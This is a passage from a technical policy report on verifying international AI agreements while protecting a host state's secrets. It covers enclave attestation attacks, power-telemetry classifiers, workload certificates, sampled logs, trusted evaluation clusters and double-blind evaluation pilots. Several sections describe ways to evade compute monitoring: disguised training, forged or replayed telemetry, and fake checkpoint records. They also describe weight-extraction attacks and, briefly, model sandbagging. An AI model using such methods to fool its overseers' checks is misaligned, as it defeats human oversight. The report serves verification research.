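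The physical attacks published in 2025 are more serious because vendors can't fix them with an ordinary update. All of them require attaching a device to the server's memory. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the devices at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven says its team's device cost less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that both methods can attack the keys its older SGX enclaves use to sign attestations.

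Those two attacks worked on an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the work to current servers with equipment that cost under $1,000, compared with earlier researchers' estimate of around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and took other secret keys from an enclave on one of AMD's newest processors. They also ran GPU workloads with no enclave protection while passing Nvidia's attestation, and presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They did this by breaking the CPU enclave that the GPU relies on, so Nvidia's attestation can be defeated without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip.

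The vendors do not consider themselves responsible for preventing these physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption in its current processors. New hardware could fix the flaw, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for it unrealistic. An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

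The vendors' position is reasonable for a commercial cloud, where guards and locked cages keep most people away from the servers. In an inspection, the host owns the building and employs the guards, so the inspector has to worry about the access that the vendors exclude. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible, as international nuclear inspections do. The inspector could follow that approach by putting seals on the servers. With eight accelerators to a server, the inspector would need to seal about 12,500 servers and check some of them regularly, and the host would have to let the inspector's staff in to do so.

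### Why a stolen key harms both sides

A host with a stolen attestation key could deceive the inspector by signing a report that lists approved software while running something else. But a stolen key could also expose the host's own secrets. A well-designed system releases the key that decrypts a model's weights only after the receiving machine has passed attestation. A thief with a stolen attestation key could pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine enclave and receive the weights. The thief could obtain the inspector's confidential tests in the same way.

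Chuang and colleagues also found that a key from one opened machine let them sign forged reports on any CPU. They report that some enclave users have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure location, or by accepting only CPUs on a list. These checks would also help an inspector, but the host would have to disclose the machine's location and permanent device identities.

### What the host can ask for

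The host can avoid the vendor's server by checking reports on its own site. Nvidia's *Integration Options* advertises a local verifier with "zero network dependencies after setup", but according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the verifier still uses two Nvidia cloud services. One supplies the reference values and the other confirms that certificates remain valid. For isolated sites, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost, a server that keeps local copies of both. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, and a state under American export controls could find that agreement difficult to obtain.

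With a local server, the inspector loses an outside check, because the host controls the building and might alter the results. The inspector could verify the chips' original signed reports itself, but it would then see every field. Alternatively, the two sides could build several identical servers and choose among them at random, as in the warhead proposals. The local copies also go out of date, so if the host refreshes them monthly, the server might accept a stolen key for up to a month after the vendor cancels it.

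The two sides could hold the reference values jointly. They would download the signed values, compare hashes of their copies and store them under joint seal, so that neither the vendor nor one side alone could change what counts as approved software. The inspector would have to take part in approving every update, and might have to accept software with a known flaw until an update is approved. The two sides would also need a rule for expired certificates, since the certificates for the reference values in Intel's sample expire in late 2027.

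To disguise the device identities, a server on the site that both sides trust could check each chip's real identity and pass on a pseudonym. The server would have to compute the pseudonym using a secret key, because the vendor knows the identities of the chips it sold and could match plain hashes to them by hashing all 100,000 almost instantly. The host might ask for the key to be changed every month. Within a month, the inspector could still count the chips and notice if one answered twice. But it could not follow a chip from one month to the next or compare the pseudonyms with sales records, so it would find it harder to detect smuggled chips. If two sites used different keys, the host could also move chips between them and have the inspector count them twice.

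Group signatures could provide similar privacy without a server that sees the real identities. Each chip has its own signing key, but one public key verifies the signatures of the whole group, so the inspector learns that an approved chip signed but not which one. In the simplest version, one chip could answer 100,000 times and look like the whole cluster. A variant gives each chip its own tag, which stays the same during one round of inspection and changes in the next, so the inspector can count the chips. Cancelling a stolen key is harder than with ordinary certificates, because the inspector can't look up the chip's reports by its number. Many schemes let a designated party identify a signer, and the two states could split that power so neither could use it alone.

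Using group keys would require changes to current accelerators, because the certificates Nvidia's service collects identify each GPU uniquely. Somebody would also have to issue the keys, and a vendor that kept copies could still forge reports. Monthly pseudonyms are more practical for chips the host already owns. At a site the rival already knows about, they would hide most movements of individual chips while still giving the inspector a count.

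## Judging what usage logs reveal about models and methods

Attestation shows what software a chip has loaded, but not how long the chip ran it or on what data, so an inspector will also want usage logs. These range from a monthly total of chip-hours to complete copies of the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the records by purpose. Compute accounting measures the amount of computation, workload classification separates AI from other work and training from inference, and detailed verification checks properties of the model or its training data. The host's reviewer needs to rank records more finely, by what they reveal, because records that serve the same purpose can expose very different secrets.

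| Record, from least to most revealing | What an expert could infer about the model and its training | What it could reveal about military work |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours | An upper limit on the size of a training run | When the site is unusually busy |
| Operation counts | The model's approximate size | The scale of a project |
| Power traces | Training or inference, sometimes the model's family and number of layers | Whether the job is AI or something else, such as a physics simulation |
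| Performance counters | The kind of model and some of its dimensions | The kind of program |
| Traffic between chips | How the host splits a model across chips, and pieces of the model itself | Possibly the text of requests |
| Executed code | The architecture and most of the training method | Usually the purpose |
| Copies of weights or data | Everything needed to run the model or imitate its training | The task and the data behind it |

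The ranking applies to records that cover similar periods. A rival could tell when the site was busy from hourly reports of chip-hours, but not from a single count of operations for a whole year.

### What totals reveal

A chip-hour, one chip working for one hour, is the industry's standard billing unit. Baker and colleagues suggest that electricity meters on the servers could count chip-hours. Over 90 days, the host's 100,000 accelerators could log 216 million of them. To work out how many operations the chips performed, a rival would also need their utilisation, the share of peak speed they actually reached, which Baker and colleagues put at anywhere from below 1% to about 90%. If each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁴ operations at 1% utilisation and 7 × 10²⁶ at 90%.

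If the rival knew that the chips had spent all 90 days on one training run, it could assume a utilisation of around 50%, which developers commonly achieve. That gives 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A well-known recipe for efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting *D* = 20*N* gives *C* ≈ 120*N*², so the rival would estimate a model of 1.8 trillion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens.

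This estimate could be badly wrong. Developers often depart from the recipe by training smaller models on more data. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. An exact operation count would remove the uncertainty about utilisation, but not about the ratio of data to parameters or the share of parameters used for each token.

The host should still avoid reporting totals too often. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its throughput while training Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Hourly operation counts from a secret site might therefore reveal its time zone.

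Total chip-hours are weak evidence that a host has complied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre could keep a registry of what its chips did, let the inspector re-run parts of it, and then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the host declares the 90-day run and says that its chips ran at 50% utilisation. If its engineers had reached 55%, the run would have needed only 196 million chip-hours, leaving 20 million for a secret run of 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 40 times the strict treaty threshold mentioned earlier. The inspector will therefore want to know what kind of work the chips were doing.

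### What power readings reveal

Accelerators routinely report telemetry, such as their power draw and temperature, to whoever operates them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, could show that a GPU was training a model. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, the classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When training was disguised in the ways that were hardest to detect, which the classifier had not been trained on, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

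A host should be cautious about treating the nine readings as privacy-preserving. They are described that way because none contains weights, training data or training settings, but one of them, the amount of memory in use, can reveal a limit on a model's size. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of accelerator memory. If it held one complete copy of a model at 8 bits per parameter and reported 1,050 gigabytes in use, a rival who saw the reading would know that the model had at most 1.05 trillion parameters.

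Power and temperature alone can also reveal a model's design. For *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues read both about seven times a second for two minutes on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, while it ran transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their classifiers identified the family of a language model with 95% accuracy and of a vision model with 91%. The researchers report 100% accuracy for details such as the number of layers. But the classifiers chose among known configurations, and the public language models in the study had at most about three billion parameters. A rival would find it much harder to read the design of an unfamiliar model spread over thousands of chips.

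Nvidia responded to these findings by advising users to disable telemetry for sensitive work such as confidential computing. A host that followed this advice would also switch off the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's method needs. As a compromise, the host could run the classifier inside its own facility and send out only a verdict for each job, but the inspector would then depend on software that the host controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that such a host could forge the readings or replay old ones.

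One study tested a sensor that the inspector could own instead, a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200. The probe took 10 million samples a second in five-second recordings while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. It could recognize training mainly by the moment when the chip updates the weights. The disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. After a rule was added for the hardest case, an improved classifier caught at least 98% of attempts, including those with disguises it had not seen. These results come from a single GPU and models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

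The host would have to certify the probe, which might also pick up secrets. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that attackers have long used power measurements to extract cryptographic keys, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the architectures and weights of neural networks from physical signals. But the inspector could use a slower probe. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful signal below 20 kilohertz, and cutting the sampling rate 256-fold made little difference to accuracy. The host could therefore insist on a limit of about 40,000 samples a second and a filter in front of the probe that both sides can inspect. This would make keys harder to steal, although the A40 results suggest that even very slow readings can reveal the number of layers.

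Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to detect undeclared work. The monitor learns the electrical signature of the work the host has declared and flags anything that looks different. This may suit a host with military workloads, because the inspector does not have to know what the declared work is for. On one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within a few seconds.

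The inspector would need honest recordings of every permitted job, made on the host's own chips. When Kimpson recorded only one kind of declared work, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. When the recordings included forbidden training, the monitor could miss such training later. The inspector would therefore want to supervise each recording, and the host would have to invite it back whenever the workloads changed.

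The host would also lose some privacy to false alarms, because each could lead to a request for more detail. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 monitored accelerators would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but even a rate 1,000 times lower would mean 11 an hour.

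One meter for the whole building would probably reveal less about any single model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a detector of this kind but tests it on simulated power traces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) judged that classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult when the adversary is a state. The newer experiments are more encouraging for inspectors, but none of them used more than eight GPUs together.

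### What counters, traffic and code reveal

Performance counters record events inside the chip, such as memory reads, for each kernel (a small program that the accelerator runs as one step of a job). Rahman and Tajdari report that the WAVE system used 24 of these counters to identify families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. Collecting the data made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, so a working data centre could hardly do it continuously.

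A program that shares a GPU with a neural network may be able to learn about the network's structure without the counters. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that infers the types and order of a network's layers from the delays when a GPU switches between tasks. The inspector's monitoring software might be able to do this, so the host should keep it off any accelerator that runs a secret model.

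Large models run on many chips that exchange data. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the largest training runs have recognisable communication patterns, which depend on how the developer divides the work. The volume and timing of traffic could therefore expose part of the training method even if nobody read the contents. Traffic patterns might also expose what users wrote. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its sub-networks, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed text from those choices. If the sub-networks are on different chips, a log of which chips exchanged data could contain much of the same information.

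A network tap is a separate device that records the contents as well. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which taps log the data, including kernels, that passes between servers or possibly between individual accelerators. The recordings could contain pieces of the weights, training data and customer requests. Taps on individual accelerators would record the most, but installing them would require modifying proprietary links that carry terabytes a second. Taps between servers are easier to add but miss data exchanged between the eight accelerators inside a server.

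Nobody could keep all of this data. A tap recording 100 gigabytes to one terabyte a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in one to 10 seconds. If each of the host's 12,500 servers had a tap running at the lower speed, the taps would record 108 exabytes a day, enough to fill 108 million such drives. The taps therefore have to analyse the data as it passes or keep only a small random sample.

Encryption causes another conflict, because the taps may record only encrypted data if the accelerators use confidential computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could disclose the keys to chips under its own supervision, or leave confidential computing off during normal operation. The second option would remove some of the host's protection against hackers. They also say that nobody has yet worked out how to check that the recorded traffic matches the declared code, so the host could give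 up a lot of data without satisfying the inspector.

A copy of the executed code would make that check easier, but it would expose the architecture, the training settings and the way the host prepares its data, which make up most of the training recipe in the inventory of secrets. The host should prove which code the chips ran instead of handing over a copy, and this matters even more for weights and data.

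### How a workload certificate works

The workload certificate that Baker and colleagues propose could provide this proof. Every accelerator and CPU in the cluster would have to run approved system software, which secure boot keeps in place. When the host loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. Loading the code also declares it.

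The system software then checks the declaration against what the chips do. It has to examine the code and the movement of data inside the cluster, not just what leaves at the end of training, because the host could hide a forbidden model inside a harmless-looking file. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so the declared weights should be involved in those exchanges. The software can also test whether the model meets the agreement's rules.

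Baker and colleagues give several options for running these checks, which differ in how much they expose. The system software could run tests that both sides know, the inspector could run undisclosed tests in an enclave that returns only a few bits, or the software could log data for the inspector to test later. The host should prefer the first option, because it can examine the tests in advance and no detailed log has to be kept after the job ends.

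Finally, the software signs a record, which can include hashes of the code, data and model, the chip-hours used and the identities of the chips. The identities help show that the host did not mix in chips without the approved software, but the host should ask for the monthly pseudonyms described earlier instead of permanent numbers. Baker and colleagues report that open-source software already provides a limited version of such certificates. It is still difficult to identify weights and data that the host has deliberately obscured.

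A host could also simply withhold an incriminating certificate. Baker and colleagues offer several ways to detect this:

- The chip keeps a count of its certificates in secure storage. If the signed count is 500 and the host hands over 499, one is missing.
- The chip keeps the certificates in memory and proves that it has had power the whole time, so nobody could have erased them by restarting it.
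- The inspector adds up the chip-hours on the certificates. If the site used 2.4 million in a day and the certificates cover 2.35 million, the host has to explain the other 50,000.
- The chip throttles itself until the inspector confirms that it has received the certificate, as in the combination of logging and disablement described at the start.

The host should prefer the count, which reveals only how many jobs a chip has run and gives the inspector no control over the chip. The host and the inspector would still need a rule for broken chips, since a chip's count may be lost when it fails.

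### Handing over hashes first and records later

The certificates can stay in the host's building. In a commitment scheme, the host hashes each record and gives the inspector only the hash. The inspector later picks some records, and the host shows them to the inspector, who checks that they match the hashes. The host cannot feasibly find a different record with the same hash, so it can't rewrite a record after learning the inspector picked it.

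The records to open have to be chosen at random, after the hashes are submitted. The inspector should not control the choice alone, or it could pick the most sensitive records every time. Each side could commit to a secret random number and reveal it only once the hashes are submitted, and the combined numbers would determine which records to open. With network taps, the draw would have to be automatic, because a tap that passes 100 gigabytes a second and has one terabyte of storage would overwrite its data after 10 seconds.

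The host can give the inspector a single 32-byte hash that commits it to every record of the day. To compute it, the host hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one is left. To prove that a record is one of 300,000, the host supplies the record and up to 19 other hashes, which total about 600 bytes.

The inspector could guess short usage records from their hashes, just as it could guess settings in an attestation report. A record of a job's purpose (one of 16), the number of servers it used (up to 12,500) and the hour of the day it started has only 4.8 million possible versions, which an ordinary computer could hash in seconds. The host should again add a secret random number before hashing. It should use a new number for each record and reveal that number only if it has to open the record. If it used the same number for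 every record, opening one would let the inspector guess all the others.

Fresh random numbers also stop the inspector from matching hashes to count how often the host used each model. But the inspector sometimes needs a match, for instance to confirm that the host deployed the same model it submitted for testing. The host could prove the match for those two records alone.

### Comparing full logs, daily totals and a sample

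Suppose the host in the example makes one record per server per hour, or 300,000 records a day from 12,500 servers. If it secretly uses 2,000 accelerators, or 250 servers, for a day of forbidden training, this produces 6,000 records that do not match the declared work. If the inspector opens each record with probability *p*, the chance of opening at least one of *m* such records is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The table compares a sample of 0.1% with the alternatives and assumes that opening a false record always exposes it.

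| What the inspector gets | What it learns about the host | Chance of catching 250 servers in a day | Chance of catching one server in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Every job on every server, hour by hour | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Daily totals | Total chip-hours and the declared amount of work | Close to zero, if its estimates are uncertain by more than 2% | Close to zero |
| 0.1% sample, about 300 records | The contents of those records and roughly how busy the site was | 99.8% | 2.4% |

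The sample catches the large project almost as reliably as full logs, while leaving 99.9% of the records unopened. It is much less likely to catch small projects, though the chance grows the longer they run. One undeclared server would have a 51% chance of being discovered over 30 days. If opening a false record exposed it only one time in ten, the chance of catching the 250 servers would fall from 99.8% to 45%.

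The host should therefore define the smallest violation that matters before agreeing to a sampling rate. Reaching the strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations at 50% utilisation would take about 556,000 chip-hours and generate about 69,000 records. An inspector with perfect checks could open one record in 15,000, or about 20 a day for the whole site, and have a 99% chance of catching such a project. An inspector that doubted its checks could reasonably ask to open more.

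Sampling does little to protect secrets that appear in every record. A 0.1% sample would mean opening about 27,000 records over a 90-day training run, and if each contained the training code, opening one would reveal it. At the same rate, a service that answered 100 million requests a day would have 100,000 of them opened, which could expose many customers. Anyone who saw 300 random records from one day could also estimate the share of servers in use that day to within about six percentage points. The host should therefore open the sample only inside a facility that both sides have secured, and release only whether the records matched its declarations.

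## Testing a model without handing over its weights, code or data

Logs and certificates can show which model a host trained, but not what the model can do. If an agreement forbids models that help people build biological weapons, someone has to question the model to check. An inspector who suspects that a training record is false may also want to rerun part of the training. Both tasks require the model's weights, and rerunning the training also requires the code and data. Baker and colleagues propose doing this work in a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides secure.

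### Inside a trusted cluster

The inspector provides, guards and operates the machines. The host controls the room around them, including every cable and everyone who leaves. With this division of labour, a session could go as follows:

1. The inspector installs machines from suppliers it trusts, and the host cuts them off from all outside networks.
2. The host shields the room. Baker and colleagues think this may take a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
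3. The host brings in the selected records, and the machines check them against the hashes it handed over earlier.
4. The inspector's operators run the agreed programs while the host's staff check that the screens show only what they should.
5. The host's staff confirm that the result has the agreed form and length, then let it leave.
6. The host searches the operators for storage devices, and the two sides clear the machines together.

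The host has much less to certify here than on its own accelerators. A hidden function in the inspector's machines could read every weight, but it would still have to get them past the shielding, the searches or the check on the result. The host can therefore concentrate on those safeguards instead of on 80 billion transistors. The inspector benefits too, because the host never has the machines to itself.

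People are harder to control than cables, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could bribe a guard. They note that hosts already accept this risk in their own data centres. The risk may be somewhat greater here, since the agreement lets the rival's operators work next to the weights.

After the test, the machines may still hold the host's secrets. Cutting the power clears ordinary working memory, but drives and firmware chips keep their contents, and a few megabytes could hold a training recipe or thousands of keys. The inspector supplied the wiping software, so the host can't trust it to erase everything. The safest rule for the host is to let no part that can store data leave, and to shred old machines while both sides watch. The inspector then couldn't take a used machine home to check it for tampering. It could examine an identical spare, but that wouldn't reveal tampering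 with the machine that ran the test.

Destroying the equipment would at least be affordable. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. These chips would cost $480,000 at the price used earlier, compared with $3 billion for the host's cluster.

The two sides also have to agree where to put the building. The host could seize the machines and read the inspector's tests if the building were in its territory, but the weights would have to leave the country if it were anywhere else. Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Harack and colleagues think such a facility, together with new verification hardware in ordinary data centres, could make rules on data-centre AI verifiable within a few years if states made a serious effort.

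### Rerunning part of a training run

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The inspector can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, load the earlier one into the trusted cluster and see whether the declared code and data produce the later one. For a model already in use, the inspector can repeat a random sample of past requests and compare the new answers with the originals.

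Suppose the trusted cluster has 1,000 accelerators as fast as the host's, and the inspector wants to check the 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators. With hourly checkpoints, each segment would take 100 hours to repeat, so the inspector could check two in about nine days. If the host had faked a tenth of the run, the inspector would have a 19% chance of picking at least one faked segment. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the inspector could check 13 segments in the same time, raising the chance to about 75%, but the host would have to store six times as many copies of the weights.

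A segment that reproduces correctly could still be fake. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data file, so that rerunning it produces exactly the declared result. The inspector therefore needs evidence that nobody could have produced the record without doing the work. It can require random starting weights and a random data order, which make it hard to prepare a false record in advance. It can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it, as real checkpoints usually have.

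Baker and colleagues call these defences heuristic and warn that new attacks might get round them. A random data order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

An honest host could fail the test too, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips, or even on the same chip. In the example, the inspector can bring the same type of accelerator, since its own industry makes them. If the host had designed its own chips, it might have to rewrite its code for the inspector's chips. Simulating the host's chips instead would be practical only on a very small scale. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead at around 10,000 times.

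### Why secret questions worry the host

Harack gives two reasons for the inspector to hide its questions. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a host that knew the questions could train its model to pass them while still violating the intent of the rule.

A test question that the host can't read may be designed to extract information. For example, a model trained on defence documents might know the location of a hidden site. Twenty-nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions could locate it to within a square kilometre, while the host would see only a list of passes and fails. Keeping the tests secret also prevents the host from working out some of the results in advance, which would help it notice anything unexpected in the output.

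Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. On a trusted cluster, this means the host can inspect the program that sends questions to the model, but not the questions themselves. The host can then limit what leaves the room, how many questions the inspector may ask and what the test code may read. It can also require the inspector to disclose the questions later.

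### How much an answer can carry

A pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit, so 1,000 of them carry at most 1,000 bits. A free-text answer of 500 tokens can carry up to about 8,600 bits, because each token from the 160,000-token vocabulary used earlier can carry at most about 17.3 bits. One thousand such answers can carry about 8.6 million bits.

| What leaves the room | Most it can carry | Enough to reveal | What the inspector gives up |
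|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole test | 1 bit | Whether a site is active | How close the model came to failing |
| The number of passes out of 1,000 | Just under 10 bits | The size of a cluster, to the nearest thousand chips | Which questions the model failed |
| 1,000 separate passes or fails | 1,000 bits (125 bytes) | Three cryptographic keys | The wording of the answers |
| 1,000 answers of 500 tokens | 8.6 million bits (1.1 megabytes) | A written training recipe, or 500 customer requests | Nothing |

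Ordinary answers carry much less than this maximum, because most words are partly predictable from the words before them. The host should still plan for the maximum, since rigged test software could choose the tokens. Stealing weights through the answers would still be slow. The compressed 20-gigabyte copy considered earlier would take about 18,500 rounds of free-text answers, or 160 million rounds of pass-or-fail answers.

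An inspector who sees only pass-or-fail results has to rely on grading software inside the room. If the software marked an evasive answer as harmless, the inspector would never see the mistake. The inspector would also find it harder to notice sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The host could offer to let the inspector's staff read a few answers inside the room, but they would remember what they read.

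### Limiting the questions and the test code

The host should negotiate an annual limit on questions, including repeated ones, because an inspector can accumulate information across tests even if each test is limited. An inspector who asked 1,000 pass-or-fail questions every week could extract up to 52,000 bits in a year, about as much as three customer requests.

A tight limit on questions hinders an inspector most when the behaviour being tested for is rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an inspector has a 63% chance of seeing at least one by asking 1,000 questions, but less than a 10% chance by asking 100. The host could allow more questions in return for a shorter result. An inspector who asked 10,000 questions and received only the number of passes would learn at most about 13 bits of information.

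Baker and colleagues also suggest letting the test code run the model but not read individual weights. This would stop a hidden test from copying chosen weights into its answers, but the inspector would lose some of its best tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists several tests for which many evaluators want direct access to the weights. Some examine or alter a model's internal activity while it runs, and others measure how likely it is to produce a particular token.

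The host may also want to hide parts of its own code. Trask and colleagues let either side hide sections if software confirms that those sections use only approved basic operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, which can't send data over a network. But an approved operation could still write a secret into the agreed result, so the host would also need to limit the output.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows why the host should be careful about letting test code report probabilities. It describes an attack on the model's last layer, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary and *h* columns. The model multiplies this matrix by *h* internal numbers to get a score for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 160,000, each list of scores has 160,000 entries, but they all depend on the same *h* numbers. An outsider who collects somewhat more than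 *h* lists can use linear algebra to work out *h* and recover the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. An outsider who gets less, such as the probabilities of only the top few tokens, can still carry out the attack by first reconstructing the full scores.

If *h* were 8,000, the matrix would hold 1.28 billion numbers, or about 0.13% of a trillion-parameter model. At 16 bits each, that is 2.6 gigabytes, about 20 million times what 1,000 pass-or-fail answers can carry. A host that releases only passes and fails therefore rules out this attack. But the evaluators in the 2026 paper want token probabilities, which the attack exploits. The inspector can still use them if the software analyses them inside the room and releases only a verdict.

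### Disclosing the tests later

The inspector could commit to its questions by hash before the test, as the host does with its records, and reveal them afterwards so the host could check that none was a disguised attempt at espionage. This would deter an inspector who wanted the agreement to last, but the host couldn't take back anything already leaked.

Disclosing every question would also prevent the inspector from reusing the test, because the host could train its next model on the questions. The inspector could disclose a random sample instead. If ten of 1,000 questions were designed to extract secrets, disclosing 100 at random would have about a 65% chance of exposing at least one of the ten, and the inspector could reuse the other 900. Questions about weapons could stay in the trusted cluster, where a few cleared members of the host's staff could read them, but the inspector would have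 to trust those people not to help train the model.

These limits work best when the two sides write the test program in advance. The inspector may instead want human auditors who can follow up on a suspicious answer. Baker and colleagues warn that sending intermediate results to auditors weakens confidentiality, and mention physically isolating volunteer auditors. AI auditors could also adapt their questions, and the host could have their memory erased afterwards. But it is unclear when AI auditors will be reliable enough, and the inspector would have to bring another valuable model into a room that the host controls.

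### What two pilots tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot of this approach that used confidential computing instead of guards and walls. The UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined ran it. The owners of the model and the test questions each provided mock files so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the originals. Both owners then reviewed and approved the code. The model and questions travelled over an encrypted connection to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which used an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Only the researcher who had started the test received the result, and the enclave then deleted the remaining data and shut down.

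The pilot protected no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says only that the run took under two hours, and adds that Anthropic could read the test code but not the dataset.

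Both sides still had to trust the makers of the hardware and the Microsoft and Nvidia services that checked the enclave. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, so a host with a secret architecture could not have used the same set-up. The participants also warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which the nonprofit OpenMined published after a second pilot in 2026, says that the first pilot had not reached the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

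The second pilot did use confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. One evaluator, the AI verification research institute AVERI, used prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud.

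The evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intended. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Here Google owned the model, provided the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Google's proprietary code remained in the system because removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect everything, which it knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source, because each build required private signing keys.

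AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, and Google could not read the questions or the answers. This protected AVERI's test, but a state host would object that it also gave AVERI a free-text channel that Google could not check. In a treaty inspection, the host should insist on grading inside the enclave and a short result that it can read before release.

The pilots also don't show that enclaves could withstand an attack by a state. Both pilots used AMD or Intel processors, and the attacks by Chuang and colleagues worked on both companies' enclaves. The pilots' procedures for mock files, joint approval and hidden code would still be useful in a trusted cluster, where guards and shielding add protection that commercial enclaves lack.

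### Proving an answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust an enclave or a guard. It lets one party show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The host would commit to its weights, run the model on the inspector's questions and prove that the committed weights produced the answers. The inspector could check the proof without seeing the weights.

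Producing the proof takes much more computation than running the model. The ratio is uncertain for a trillion-parameter model, but the host can calculate how large a ratio its cluster could handle. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would take about 10¹⁸ operations, or 2,000 chip-seconds at 50% utilisation. If the proof took 10,000 times as much work, the host would need about 5,600 chip-hours, which its cluster could complete in under four minutes. A ratio of one million would occupy the cluster for less than six hours. These figures assume that the host can spread the work evenly over all its chips.

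Proving a whole training run, however, would take too long. If the proof took only ten times as much computation as the training, the whole cluster would need 900 days to prove the 90-day run. At 10,000 times as much, it would need almost 2,500 years. The host could realistically prove only short, randomly chosen segments of the run.

Zero-knowledge proofs also don't keep the inspector's questions secret, because the host has to run the model to produce the proof and so ordinarily sees them. The proof covers only the committed weights, so the inspector would need other evidence that the host actually uses that model. A proof could replace the trusted cluster for questions the host may already know, if the computation required were acceptable, but the inspector would still want to ask secret questions in a trusted cluster or an enclave.

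## Verifying chip location without exposing sensitive sites

An inspector can use logs and tests to learn what the accelerators at a site have done, but not where missing accelerators have gone. An inspector who had approved the host's 100,000 accelerators for one site would want to know if 2,000 had since moved to a military laboratory or another country. Location is one of the smallest and most permanent secrets on the host's list. But the inspector often needs to know only which country a chip is in, and the host can prove that without revealing the building.

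### How a reply time limits distance

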